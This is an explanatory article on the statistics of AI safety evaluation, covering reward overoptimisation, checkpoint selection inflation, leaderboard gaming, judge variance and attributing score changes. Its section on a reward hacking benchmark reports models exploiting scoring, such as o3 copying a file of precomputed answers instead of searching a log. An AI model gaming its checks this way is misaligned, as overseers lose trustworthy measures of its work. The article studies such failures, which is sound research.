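Gao and colleagues asked which variant of Goodhart's law explained the decline in the gold score. They proved that normally distributed, independent noise alone makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall, so they attributed the decline mainly to the extremal variant. This is plausible, but they acknowledged that their experiment doesn't rule out noise with a heavier tail. They did not expect any adversarial behaviour, because the models were too weak for it.

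Later work found the same shape without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for the methods' bias toward long answers did not stop the decline in quality.

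More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied both the amount of optimisation and the quality of the proxy in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and, separately, the exp(β × proxy) reweighting described above. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any level of optimisation.

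Up to that peak, optimising the proxy also improved the target. The peak rose slowly with the amount of preference data, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of the theory, 500 times as much data increases the attainable gain by only about 40%. The exact form of this growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better.

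According to the theory, over-optimisation never happens if each answer's proxy score is the best possible estimate of its true reward given the data. The optimised model's true reward then equals its proxy score on average, however strong the optimisation. Trained reward models don't estimate true reward this well, especially for unusual answers.

Developers can't use this result directly to decide when to stop, because Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the gold model, which developers don't have. The gold model also supplied the proxy's training labels in both this experiment and Gao's, so the measured gap leaves out any difference between those labels and people's real preferences. All three studies measured the general quality of answers, so they are good evidence that the curve can bend but give little indication of where it would bend for a harmful-response rate.

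### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

Evidence about released models is more indirect. Outsiders can't retrain them with more or less optimisation, but they can compare models that a developer trained differently. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting how the scoring works instead of doing the task. The models worked as agents on jobs such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. In one run, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a large log for certain records, but it found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. The *exploit rate* is the share of scored runs that included such a shortcut.

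Two of the models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero, share the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The exploit rate was 0.6% for V3 (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and 13.9% for R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero had the higher exploit rate in all four families of tasks. It also completed slightly more tasks correctly (81.2% against 77.8%), so someone choosing by success rate alone would have preferred it.

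A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, and one would expect it if optimising for a checkable reward teaches a model to look for shortcuts. But the comparison only suggests this cause, because the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after the initial training. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason. It also covers only one pair of models, with no intermediate amounts of reinforcement learning that could show whether the exploit rate rises as the amount increases. The comparison also doesn't show the effect of training on this benchmark's score, because the benchmark didn't exist when DeepSeek trained the models.

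Thaman points out that at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike, the models that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher exploit rates. At OpenAI the rates run from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. But those models also differ in capability and age. In the Anthropic pair, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an exploit rate of 3.9% and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no exploits, which could equally be evidence that later training removed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed 86.2% of its tasks, so a high success rate doesn't require a high exploit rate.

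The reported rates are also hard to reconcile with the number of runs. The paper describes 240 steps and 35 chains of tasks per model, or roughly 70 scored runs for each family of tasks. A single exploit in 70 runs would be a rate of 1.4%, yet V3's reported rates for the four families lie between 0.4% and 0.8%. Either there were more runs than the paper describes, or the runs were weighted in a way it doesn't explain. This hardly affects the overall contrast between the models, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact ratio. The ratio also depends on the tasks. On harder versions, V3's rate was 3.9% and R1-Zero's was 22.3%, which reduces the ratio from about 23 to 6 but widens the difference.

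### Picking the best of several checkpoints

Selection can make a score misleading even if training has had no effect at all. Suppose that a developer has *K* equally safe checkpoints and tests them all. Chance will make some look better than others, and the developer picks the best-looking one. Its score will be too good by about

inflation = E[max of *K* draws] × noise,

where the noise is the standard error of one score, and the first factor is the average of the largest of *K* random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

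A developer might test 13 checkpoints, each with a true harmful-response rate of 7%, on separate sets of 200 requests. The standard error of each score is about 1.8 percentage points. The lowest of the 13 scores will fall on average about 1.67 standard errors below the true rate, or 1.67 × 1.8 ≈ 3 points, so the best checkpoint will score about 4%. (An exact calculation, which accounts for harmful responses being whole numbers, gives 4.2%.) On a new set of requests, the same checkpoint will score about 7%.

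In the running example, the March score could come from a model chosen as the best of 13 candidates, and the June score from a model that was the only candidate. If the developer chose the best of 13 in both months, both scores would be about 3 points too low, and the comparison between them would be fair.

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the size of the test:

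| Checkpoints tested | E[max] | Inflation with 200 requests | Inflation with 2,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 13 | 1.67 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

Developers more often give all the checkpoints the same requests. The errors that the checkpoints share then cancel, as in a paired comparison, and only the remaining errors contribute to the inflation. If the checkpoints' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the noise falls to √(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.71 times its previous value, and the expected inflation for 13 checkpoints drops to about 2.1 points.

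Real checkpoints also differ in safety, so selection does some good. Suppose that their true rates vary around 7% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the same as the noise. Measured scores will then have a standard deviation of √(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.6 points, and the best of 13 will score about 2.7%. True differences make up half of the total variance, so half of that checkpoint's advantage over the average is real, and its true rate will be about 4.9%. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. The proxy (the measured score) and the target (the true rate) both improve, but the target improves less.

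A fresh set of requests removes the inflation that came from the old requests, as long as the developer doesn't use the new results to choose a checkpoint again, but it doesn't remove the judge's errors. A checkpoint that won because its style happened to score well with that judge will win again on new requests. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that evaluations with a single judge and a single prompt wording leave more of this error for developers to exploit. Using data from a public leaderboard, Messing estimates that spreading the evaluation over better-chosen judges and prompts would reduce the possible range of gaming by about 43%.

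### Leaderboards and reused tests

Selection inflation depends on the number of candidates, which readers can rarely tell from published scores. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking that companies use in their publicity. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the results they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

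If all 27 versions were equally good, the highest rating would be about two standard errors too high, or 20 points if chance typically moved a rating by 10. The versions were probably not equally good, however, and trying several before a release is a normal way to develop a product. The count shows that Meta had the opportunity for a large inflation, but not how large the inflation was.

Arena's ratings measure what users like, not how safe a model is, but choosing the best of several candidates would inflate a safety score in the same way. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say they began investigating after one of their own models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. The researchers recommend that Arena publish every result, with no option to withdraw a bad one, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Publishing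 the number of candidates would at least let readers estimate the inflation.

Companies whose models appear on Arena receive users' requests and votes, which they can use to train their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than 30%. The researchers also trained models on mixtures with different amounts of this data. Raising its share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

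Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to Arena. Some of it may be real improvement at what Arena's users ask for. A test from the same source can't separate the two, and the difference matters more for safety. Suppose a developer trains its model on the 14 requests that drew harmful answers in a public test of 200. If the model learns only to refuse those 14, its rate of harmful answers drops from 7% to zero on the public test and stays at 7% on fresh requests. If it learns to recognise what made the requests harmful, both rates fall. If it learns some of each, the rate on fresh requests might fall only to 5%, and the public rate would still be zero.

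A test's age is a poor guide to how much training and selection have affected its scores. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a 2026 analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that 29 had high or very high *saturation*, meaning that the leading models' scores had become too close to tell apart. Saturation affected 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, but with only 60 benchmarks, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Models may also have saturated a benchmark because they mastered the material. Measuring how much of a good score on an old test carries over to new requests requires a new set, written to the same specification and withheld from developers.

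## Dividing the spread of scores among its sources

A developer who wants a steadier safety score has to decide whether to add more requests, judges, wordings of the judge's instructions, or reruns. *Generalisability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, helps with this decision by measuring how much each source adds to the spread of scores. Classical test theory puts all the error into a single term, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains in a study of human and AI markers for a Chinese language exam. Generalisability theory splits that term into *variance components*, one for each source.

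### A crossed study on a small table

In a *crossed* study, the evaluator scores the same material under every combination of conditions. Suppose that three judges each mark the same 200 answers under three wordings of their instructions. These are the invented harmful-response rates, in per cent:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
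| Judge B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge C | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

A developer who used judge A with wording 3 in March and judge C with wording 2 in June would report a rise from 4% to 7% for identical answers.

A judge's *main effect* is the difference between its average and the overall average. The main effects are −2 points for judge A, 0 for B and +2 for C, and those of the wordings are −1, 0 and +1. If these effects added up, judge B would give 5% under wording 2. It gives 6%, and the extra point is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of the wording depends on the judge. Six of the nine cells differ by one point from what the main effects predict.

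The variance components follow in three steps, all in squared percentage points:

- Interaction: the six differences, squared, add up to 6. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives 1.5.
- Judge: the averages 3, 5 and 7 have a variance of 4. Each is an average over three cells, so the interaction alone would give them a variance of 1.5/3 = 0.5. Subtracting that leaves 3.5.
- Wording: the averages 4, 5 and 6 have a variance of 1, which leaves 0.5 after the same subtraction.

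The total is 5.5, of which the judges account for 64%, the interaction for 27% and the wording for 9%.

With only one run in each cell, the interaction component also contains any random variation in the judging. Reruns can separate the two, but only if the judge produces a new response each time. When *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) repeated a large number of judgements, 99.8% of the repeats were at first copies of earlier responses stored by an intermediary service, which would have made the judges seem perfectly consistent.

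Real studies usually analyse single verdicts instead of averages, and they include the requests as another source. The evaluator fits a *mixed-effects model*, which treats each verdict as a sum:

verdict = overall average + request + judge + wording + interactions + remainder.

Software then estimates all the variances together. The statistical model is called "mixed" because it can contain both random and fixed factors. A factor is *random* if its levels represent a larger set that the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about, as the requests in a test usually do. It is *fixed* if the evaluator cares only about the levels in the study. Judges can be either. If a developer always uses judge A, the judge is fixed and the component of 3.5 no longer counts as error, but the score then measures only how often judge A would call the AI model's answers harmful.

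### Projecting the error of another design

Once an evaluator has the components, predicting the error of a test that nobody has run yet is simple arithmetic. Each component shrinks in proportion to the number of levels that the test averages over. For *N* requests, *J* judges and *V* wordings, and leaving out the interactions that involve requests,

error variance = request/*N* + judge/*J* + wording/*V* + (judge × wording)/(*J* *V*).

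At a rate of 5%, the draw of 200 requests and their answers adds 0.05 × 0.95/200, or about 2.4 squared points. The projections for the invented example are then:

| Requests | Judges | Wordings | Verdicts to pay for | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 600 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 600 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 3 | 3 | 1,800 | 2.0 |

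Six hundred verdicts from three judges give a more accurate result than 2,000 from one. Adding wordings to the three judges helps very little.

The same components explain why more requests can make a confidence interval less trustworthy. The usual interval accounts only for random variation in the sampled requests and answers, so it narrows as requests are added. But it is centred on the rate from one judge and one wording, which can be far from the average over all the judges and wordings the evaluator might have used. In the example, a nominal 95% interval would contain that average about 72% of the time with 200 requests but only about 31% with 2,000, even though the larger test gives a slightly better estimate.

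Messing studied 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, which language models judged in place of people. Intervals based on one judge and one wording did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average of all 15 combinations of judge and wording only 78% of the time.

### Judge disagreement in a safety benchmark

Messing calls the combined error from all these sources *total evaluation error*, and estimated it for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. Four models each answered 36 requests, which gave 141 answers after Messing dropped three. Three judges marked each answer repeatedly under five wordings. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and the variation came mostly from borderline cases in which the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was good enough.

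The judges' main effects accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Differences between answers within the same hazard category added 20.8%, the interaction between answer and judge 16.7%, and the interaction between wording and judge 12.4%. Wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%.

It would be easy to conclude that the wording of the judge's instructions hardly matters. But these shares appear to describe the full study, in which averaging over five wordings and three judges has already shrunk some components more than others. We can undo that averaging to see what a test with one judge and one wording would look like:

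| Source | Published share | Calculated share with one judge and one wording |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | 34% |
| Answer | 20.8% | 5% |
| Answer × judge | 16.7% | 13% |
| Wording × judge | 12.4% | 48% |

The calculated column leaves out the smaller components, which the paper doesn't list individually. In the cheap design that most evaluators use, the interaction between wording and judge would be the largest source of error. Changing the wording raises some judges' scores and lowers others', so the effect nearly cancels out in the average over judges but can badly distort any single judge's scores. This agrees with Zhang's finding that rewording one judge's instructions could move a model's harmful-response rate by 20 points.

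Messing projects that using three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The calculated shares give the same figure, which is some reassurance that they are right. They also show that adding judges helps more than adding wordings. At three times the cost, three judges with one wording would cut the error by about 39%, and three wordings with one judge by about 18%. Nine times as many answers with the original judge and wording would cut it by only about 8%. Messing's full study, at 120 times the original cost, would reduce the error by a further 5%.

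In the safety study and a similar one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones, so the corrected intervals are about two to three times as wide. Readers who want a result that would hold with other judges and wordings need the wider intervals. For readers who only want to know what a particular panel would say, the corrected intervals are too wide, and in Messing's simulations they contained the right value 99% to 100% of the time.

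The study is also small. If the three judges are a random sample from many, the true spread between judges could be from about half to six times the estimate. Messing repeated the analysis without each judge in turn, and the share of the three judge-related terms stayed between 68% and 83%. No single judge therefore produced the result, but this check can't show how a fourth judge would score the answers. The 141 answers also come from only 36 requests, and answers to the same request probably resemble each other.

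Messing is a contractor for MLCommons, which paid Messing's salary for the work. Messing also discloses investments in several technology companies and a forthcoming job at Google DeepMind. The main finding doesn't obviously make MLCommons look good. The first version of AILuminate used a panel of judges, but version 1.2 and later rely on a single evaluator that MLCommons trained, which always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Rerunning it on the same answers would therefore show no variation, no matter how much its verdicts differed from those of other judges.

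### What a share depends on

A source's share of the variance depends on both the benchmark and what the researcher chose to vary. Messing's study of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is an example. MMLU has an answer key, so there is no judge. Under four wordings of the prompt, the models' accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and all the terms involving the prompt together made up 2.7% of the variance. Messing had also tried a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it ran on until the length limit cut them off. If Messing had kept that wording and scored those responses as wrong, the prompt's share would have been 70%.

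Leaving it out was reasonable, because Messing's rules require all the wordings to ask for the same answer format. But an evaluator who wants to know how the test behaves when people use it carelessly might want to include some faulty prompts. Someone who reads only the percentage can't tell whether it covers faulty prompts.

The choice of judges matters in the same way. Anand collected 350,000 judgements of the answers that 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) gave to general assistant questions. Anand wanted to know how reliably a test can distinguish the systems, so the key component was the interaction between system and judge. A judge who is equally harsh to every system does no damage to a comparison, but a judge who favours some of them does, and more questions don't help. Even with unlimited questions, the reliability of a test with one judge can't exceed

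system / (system + system × judge),

where each word stands for a variance component. For the benchmark MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.600 with all nine judges. It rose to 0.798 when Anand kept only the six current models and dropped a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate that ran through another provider.

Messing's decomposition doesn't include an interaction between the tested model and the judge. Its large judge component is therefore a reason for caution about a single score, or about comparing two scores from different judges. If the March and June tests used the same judge, most of that component would cancel out of the difference between their scores, but the interaction that Anand measured would remain. Anand's values can't be assumed to hold for safety tests, since a judge may well treat models more equally when it looks for blatant harm than when it rates general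 quality.

The ceiling also depends on the scoring format. When Anand had judges compare pairs of answers instead of rating each one from 0 to 5, the ceiling rose to 0.986, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The new format reduced one source of error but introduced another, which Anand could detect only because the study presented every pair in both orders.

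Some evaluators try to measure a judge's reliability without varying the judge or its instructions, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why this fails. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists whose correct verdicts were known. A standard measure of how consistently the ten points rank the answers was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for a perfect marker. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the same measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. The measure mostly reflected the answers because, with one judge and one wording, the data contain no variation that could be attributed to the judge.

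Even a well-designed crossed study can't detect an error that all its judges share. Suppose every judge in the invented table overlooked the same two percentage points of harm. Correcting for this would add 2 to each cell but leave the three variance components at 3.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The components also don't show the direction of a difference, because squaring removes the sign. The value 3.5 shows that judges differ a lot, but not whether the judge in March was stricter or more lenient than average, or which judge was right.

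Finding the direction of a judge's errors requires correct labels. In Zhu's data, the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Nearly all its mistakes were therefore false acceptances, which the reliability figure did not show.

### Models for yes-or-no results

The mixed-effects model above adds up effects in percentage points, so it can predict negative rates when harm is rare. If a lenient judge lowers the rate by 5 points on average, the model could predict a rate of −1% for a test that other judges score at 4%. A *generalised linear mixed model* avoids this by adding up effects on the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value. A rate of 4% becomes −3.18 and 7% becomes −2.59. The choice of scale can also change each source's share of the spread. When Messing analysed the MMLU data on the log-odds scale,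 the prompt's share rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, but the questions remained by far the largest source.

*New Report*, an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends adding such models to evaluators' usual methods. It summarises a February 2026 technical report, NIST AI 800-3, which distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from *generalised accuracy*, its performance on all questions of that kind. The usual standard error is valid for generalised accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, which treats the questions as fixed rather than random. In data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

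The components can also differ between tasks with similar average scores. A set of models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, the models answered repeated questions more consistently, but their results varied more from one question to another. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore add questions to the table task, while repeated answers would be more useful for the fallacies task. NIST also found that the new statistical models estimated generalised accuracy more precisely than simple averages did, though they required more assumptions about the data.

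A Bayesian version of the same approach is available from the UK AI Security Institute, where Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, designed it partly for tests that are too expensive to run many times. Its main advantage is *partial pooling*, which pulls the estimate for a small group towards the overall average. Suppose that a model has an overall harmful-response rate of 4% but gives 3 harmful answers to 10 requests about self-harm. If the pull is as strong as 50 further requests at the overall rate, the estimate for self-harm is

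(3 + 2)/(10 + 50) ≈ 8%,

instead of 30%. With 30 harmful answers to 100 requests, it would be 32/150 ≈ 21%, because a larger group resists the pull. The method estimates the strength of the pull from how much the groups differ, together with a *prior*, which is the evaluator's stated view of what values are plausible before seeing the data. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses Bayesian estimation for the variance components themselves, so that its reliability figures come with intervals.

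Pooling prevents false alarms from small samples, but in a safety test it could also hide a category that really is much worse than the rest, so the evaluator should report the raw counts as well.

Some of the claimed advantages over conventional statistics come from answering a different question. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding problems and 6,768 reasoning questions. They say the plain average overstates the model's overall performance because the reasoning questions dominate, whereas their method puts the overall figure halfway between the two domains. But the plain average is correct if each question matters equally. Their figure is correct for someone who gives the two domains equal weight, who could also just average the two domain scores.

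According to the AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary, the method found no meaningful difference between two models in cases where conventional tests found a significant one. The true difference was unknown, so this shows that the method is more cautious, but not that it was correct.

Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unreliable for small tests. If a model gave 2 harmful answers out of 50 in March and 140 out of 2,000 in June, the intervals would run from about 1% to 13% and from about 6% to 8%. Under the rule, the two versions would count as equally safe, although the March version's true rate could be 2% or 12%. To show that two models are equivalent, an evaluator should check that the interval for the difference between them contains only differences too small to matter.

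Neither NIST nor the AI Security Institute included a judge in these demonstrations, which used tests with checkable answers. An evaluator could treat judges as another factor in either method, but would need to use several of them.

### Consistent and scattered errors in the model itself

The same mathematics can describe the errors in a model's answers to a question, instead of the spread of a test's scores. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether advanced models will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. They asked models each question at least 30 times and split the error into squared bias and variance. The *error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes are random.

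If a request has chance *p* of drawing a harmful answer and the correct result is always a harmless one, the average squared error is *p*. The squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the incoherence is 1 − *p*. The three invented models from the discussion of sampling noise all score 4%, but their incoherence is 96% if every request has a 4% chance, 50% if 8% of requests have a 50% chance, and zero if the same 4% of requests always draw a harmful answer. The split therefore adds information. For instance, a majority vote over many answers would remove nearly all the harm in the first model and none in the third.

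Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning in every setting. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent as a group than shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was mixed, as larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more so on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The paper predicts that future failures will resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

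Incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If a model's squared bias falls from 4 to 0.5 and its variance from 4 to 2, its total error falls by more than two thirds, but its incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post by the forum user RobertM, makes this objection using a model with very small variance and even smaller bias. Such a model would count as extremely incoherent, and RobertM asks why that should reassure anyone about its goals. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the “Hot Mess” paper, replied that bad behaviour would at least be less consistent between runs. He also revised the accompanying blog post to make clear that the measure is variance's relative contribution to error.

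The finding about longer reasoning has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument can plausibly lead to more of the answer options than a short one can. If so, the pattern would come from the questions and would be weak evidence about the models. Comparing attempts at the same question, as the original paper does, doesn't rule this out.

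Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects to basing policy on the results of Hägele and colleagues. Kinne argues that their method measures whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they match reality, and that it would miss a model whose answers drift steadily away from the truth. (Kinne founded a company with a method for detecting such drift.) This is too strong for the main experiments, which compare answers with an answer key, so a steady drift would show up as growing bias if someone repeated the test. But the objection does apply where there is no key, as with the open-ended questions about AI risk. For those, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied, and a model that gave the same harmful answer every time would have had a variance of zero.

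## Explaining the change between two scores

Variance components measure how far scores typically spread, but they don't identify what caused a particular change, such as a rise in a model's harmful-response rate from 4% to 7%. The most direct way for a developer to find the cause is to keep the old model, requests and judge, and rerun the test with every combination of old and new versions.

### Crossing the old and new versions

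Suppose that the March and June tests used the same 2,000 requests, and that the developer changed both the model and the judge in between. The two published scores cover only two of the four possible combinations. If the developer saved both models' answers, each judge can mark the other month's answers to supply the missing two:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 5% |
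| New model | 4.5% | 7% |

The new judge flags more answers from either model, and the new model scores worse with either judge.

If the requests had changed too, there would be eight combinations. The developer would need four sets of answers, one from each model on each set of requests, and both judges would have to mark all four. Each further component that changes doubles the number of combinations. Some may be impossible to run, for example because a provider has retired the old model or because the old judge can't read records from a new tool.

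Repeating the original March test is also useful, even though its score is already known. If the old model, requests and judge now give 6% instead of 4%, chance is unlikely to explain the difference with 2,000 requests. Something missing from the developer's list has probably changed, such as the serving software or the model a provider runs under the same name.

### Why the order matters

The four scores don't determine how many of the three points belong to each change. If the developer switches the judge first, the score rises from 4% to 5%, and switching the model then raises it to 7%, so the judge accounts for 1 point and the model for 2. If the developer switches the model first, the score rises from 4% to 4.5% and then to 7%, so the model accounts for 0.5 points and the judge for 2.5.

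Both orders are valid. Changing only the judge adds 1 point and changing only the model adds 0.5, so the remaining 1.5 points appear only when both change. The new judge flags 20 more of the old model's answers than the old judge did, but 50 more of the new model's. The new model may produce a kind of harmful answer that the old judge missed, or the new judge may misclassify harmless answers because of the new model's style. Someone would have to read those answers to find out.

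Chance affects these figures too. Even if the new judge adds flags and never removes any, the standard error of the 1.5-point interaction is about 0.4 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.3. With 200 requests, the interval would run from about −1.1 to 4.1, and the developer couldn't tell whether the two changes interacted.

A common way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. The result is called the *Shapley value*, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In the example,

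judge: (1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75 points

model: (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 points.

The averaged values always add up to the total change, and a component that makes no difference in any combination gets a value of zero. Averaging also prevents a developer from picking the order that makes its new model look best.

But averaging gives each component half of the 1.5 points that require both changes, and this equal split is a convention rather than a measurement. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the components. Suppose that the new judge consists of a new judging model and new instructions, and that neither has any effect without the other. If the developer counts them as two components, there are six orders to average over, and the new AI model's share falls from 1.25 points to 1, although the four scores in the table stay the same. The judging model and its instructions also get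 1 point each.

The table is more useful than the averages because readers can use it to answer specific questions, whereas the average effect of 1.25 points is not the difference between any two tests that somebody could run. If human labels show that the new judge is more accurate, the best estimate of the model's effect is the 2-point difference between 5% and 7%. A developer who wants to know how the new model would have scored on the old test can use the half-point difference between 4% and 4.5%, which could easily be chance.

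### Attributing a change to inputs or outcomes

Crossed reruns require the evaluator to recreate the old conditions, which may be impossible outside a laboratory. A hospital can't treat last year's patients again under this year's conditions to see how well its software predicts their deaths. For models that predict an outcome from recorded characteristics, researchers have therefore developed methods that estimate the missing combinations from the available data.

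*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for dividing a rise in error between a mix shift and an outcome shift. Suppose the model and judge stay the same, but role-framed requests go from 20% of the total in March to 40% in June. Direct requests get a harmful answer 2% of the time in both months. For role-framed requests, the rate rises from 12% to 14.5% because users have found more effective characters for the model to play. The overall rate again rises from 4% to 7%.

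Cai and colleagues compare the two months on a *shared distribution*, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both. If a kind of request has share *p* in March and *q* in June, its weight is proportional to *pq*/(*p* + *q*). Here that produces a mix of 72% direct and 28% role-framed requests. The change then has three steps:

- Moving from the March mix to the shared mix, at the March rates, raises the overall rate from 4.0% to 4.8%. This is a mix shift of 0.8 points.
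- Replacing the March rates with the June rates, at the shared mix, raises it from 4.8% to 5.5%. This is an outcome shift of 0.7 points.
- Moving from the shared mix to the June mix, at the June rates, raises it from 5.5% to 7.0%. This is a further mix shift of 1.5 points.

The outcome shift would be 1 point at the June mix and 0.5 points at the March mix, so this method also depends on a convention. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other shared distributions would be reasonable and call part of the distinction between the two mix terms "somewhat arbitrary". One of their alternatives, which averages the two mixes, gives an outcome shift of 0.75 points, the same as the Shapley value. They report that the choice of shared distribution rarely affects their qualitative conclusions.

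The shared distribution leaves out any kind of request that appears in only one of the two months, since the other month has no rate to compare it with. If a kind of request is new in June, the method counts its effect in the last step.

Real requests don't come sorted into two groups. Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which period each case came from, and give the most weight to cases whose period it can't identify. The result depends on the information the classifier receives. For free text, the evaluator would have to choose a numerical summary of each request, and a different summary could move part of the change from one term to the other.

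Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts they had created. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without data on people's education, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to an outcome shift. This was correct, because people in Maryland were more educated than people in West Virginia with the same recorded characteristics. Retraining on West Virginia data that included education raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained the model only on people aged 25 or under, and the method attributed most of the drop in accuracy on the general population to cases that were rare or absent in training.

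*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that allows for more than two causes. The method starts from a diagram of how the variables affect one another, for example that age affects a patient's vital signs and both affect the risk of death. The arrow or arrows into each variable represent a mechanism that may have changed. The method reweights the old data to estimate what the error would be if only some of the mechanisms had changed, and then calculates each mechanism's Shapley value.

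This requires strong assumptions. The diagram must be correct and include every relevant variable, the mechanisms must be able to change independently, and the new data can't contain kinds of cases absent from the old data.

The diagram matters because the same drop in performance can have different explanations. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model predicts *Y* as half of *X*. (They allow any multiple.) In one version of the example, *Y* causes *X*, as a disease causes a symptom, and the disease becomes more severe. In the other, *X* causes *Y*, as exposure to a poison causes illness, and exposure increases. If the average of the cause rises from 0 to 2, the model's mean squared error rises by

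(1 − 0.5)² × (2² − 0²) = 1

in both versions. All of the rise should be attributed to *Y* in the first and to *X* in the second, but the size of the rise can't show which version is true. Observational data can't in general reveal the direction of cause either, so the evaluator has to know it already.

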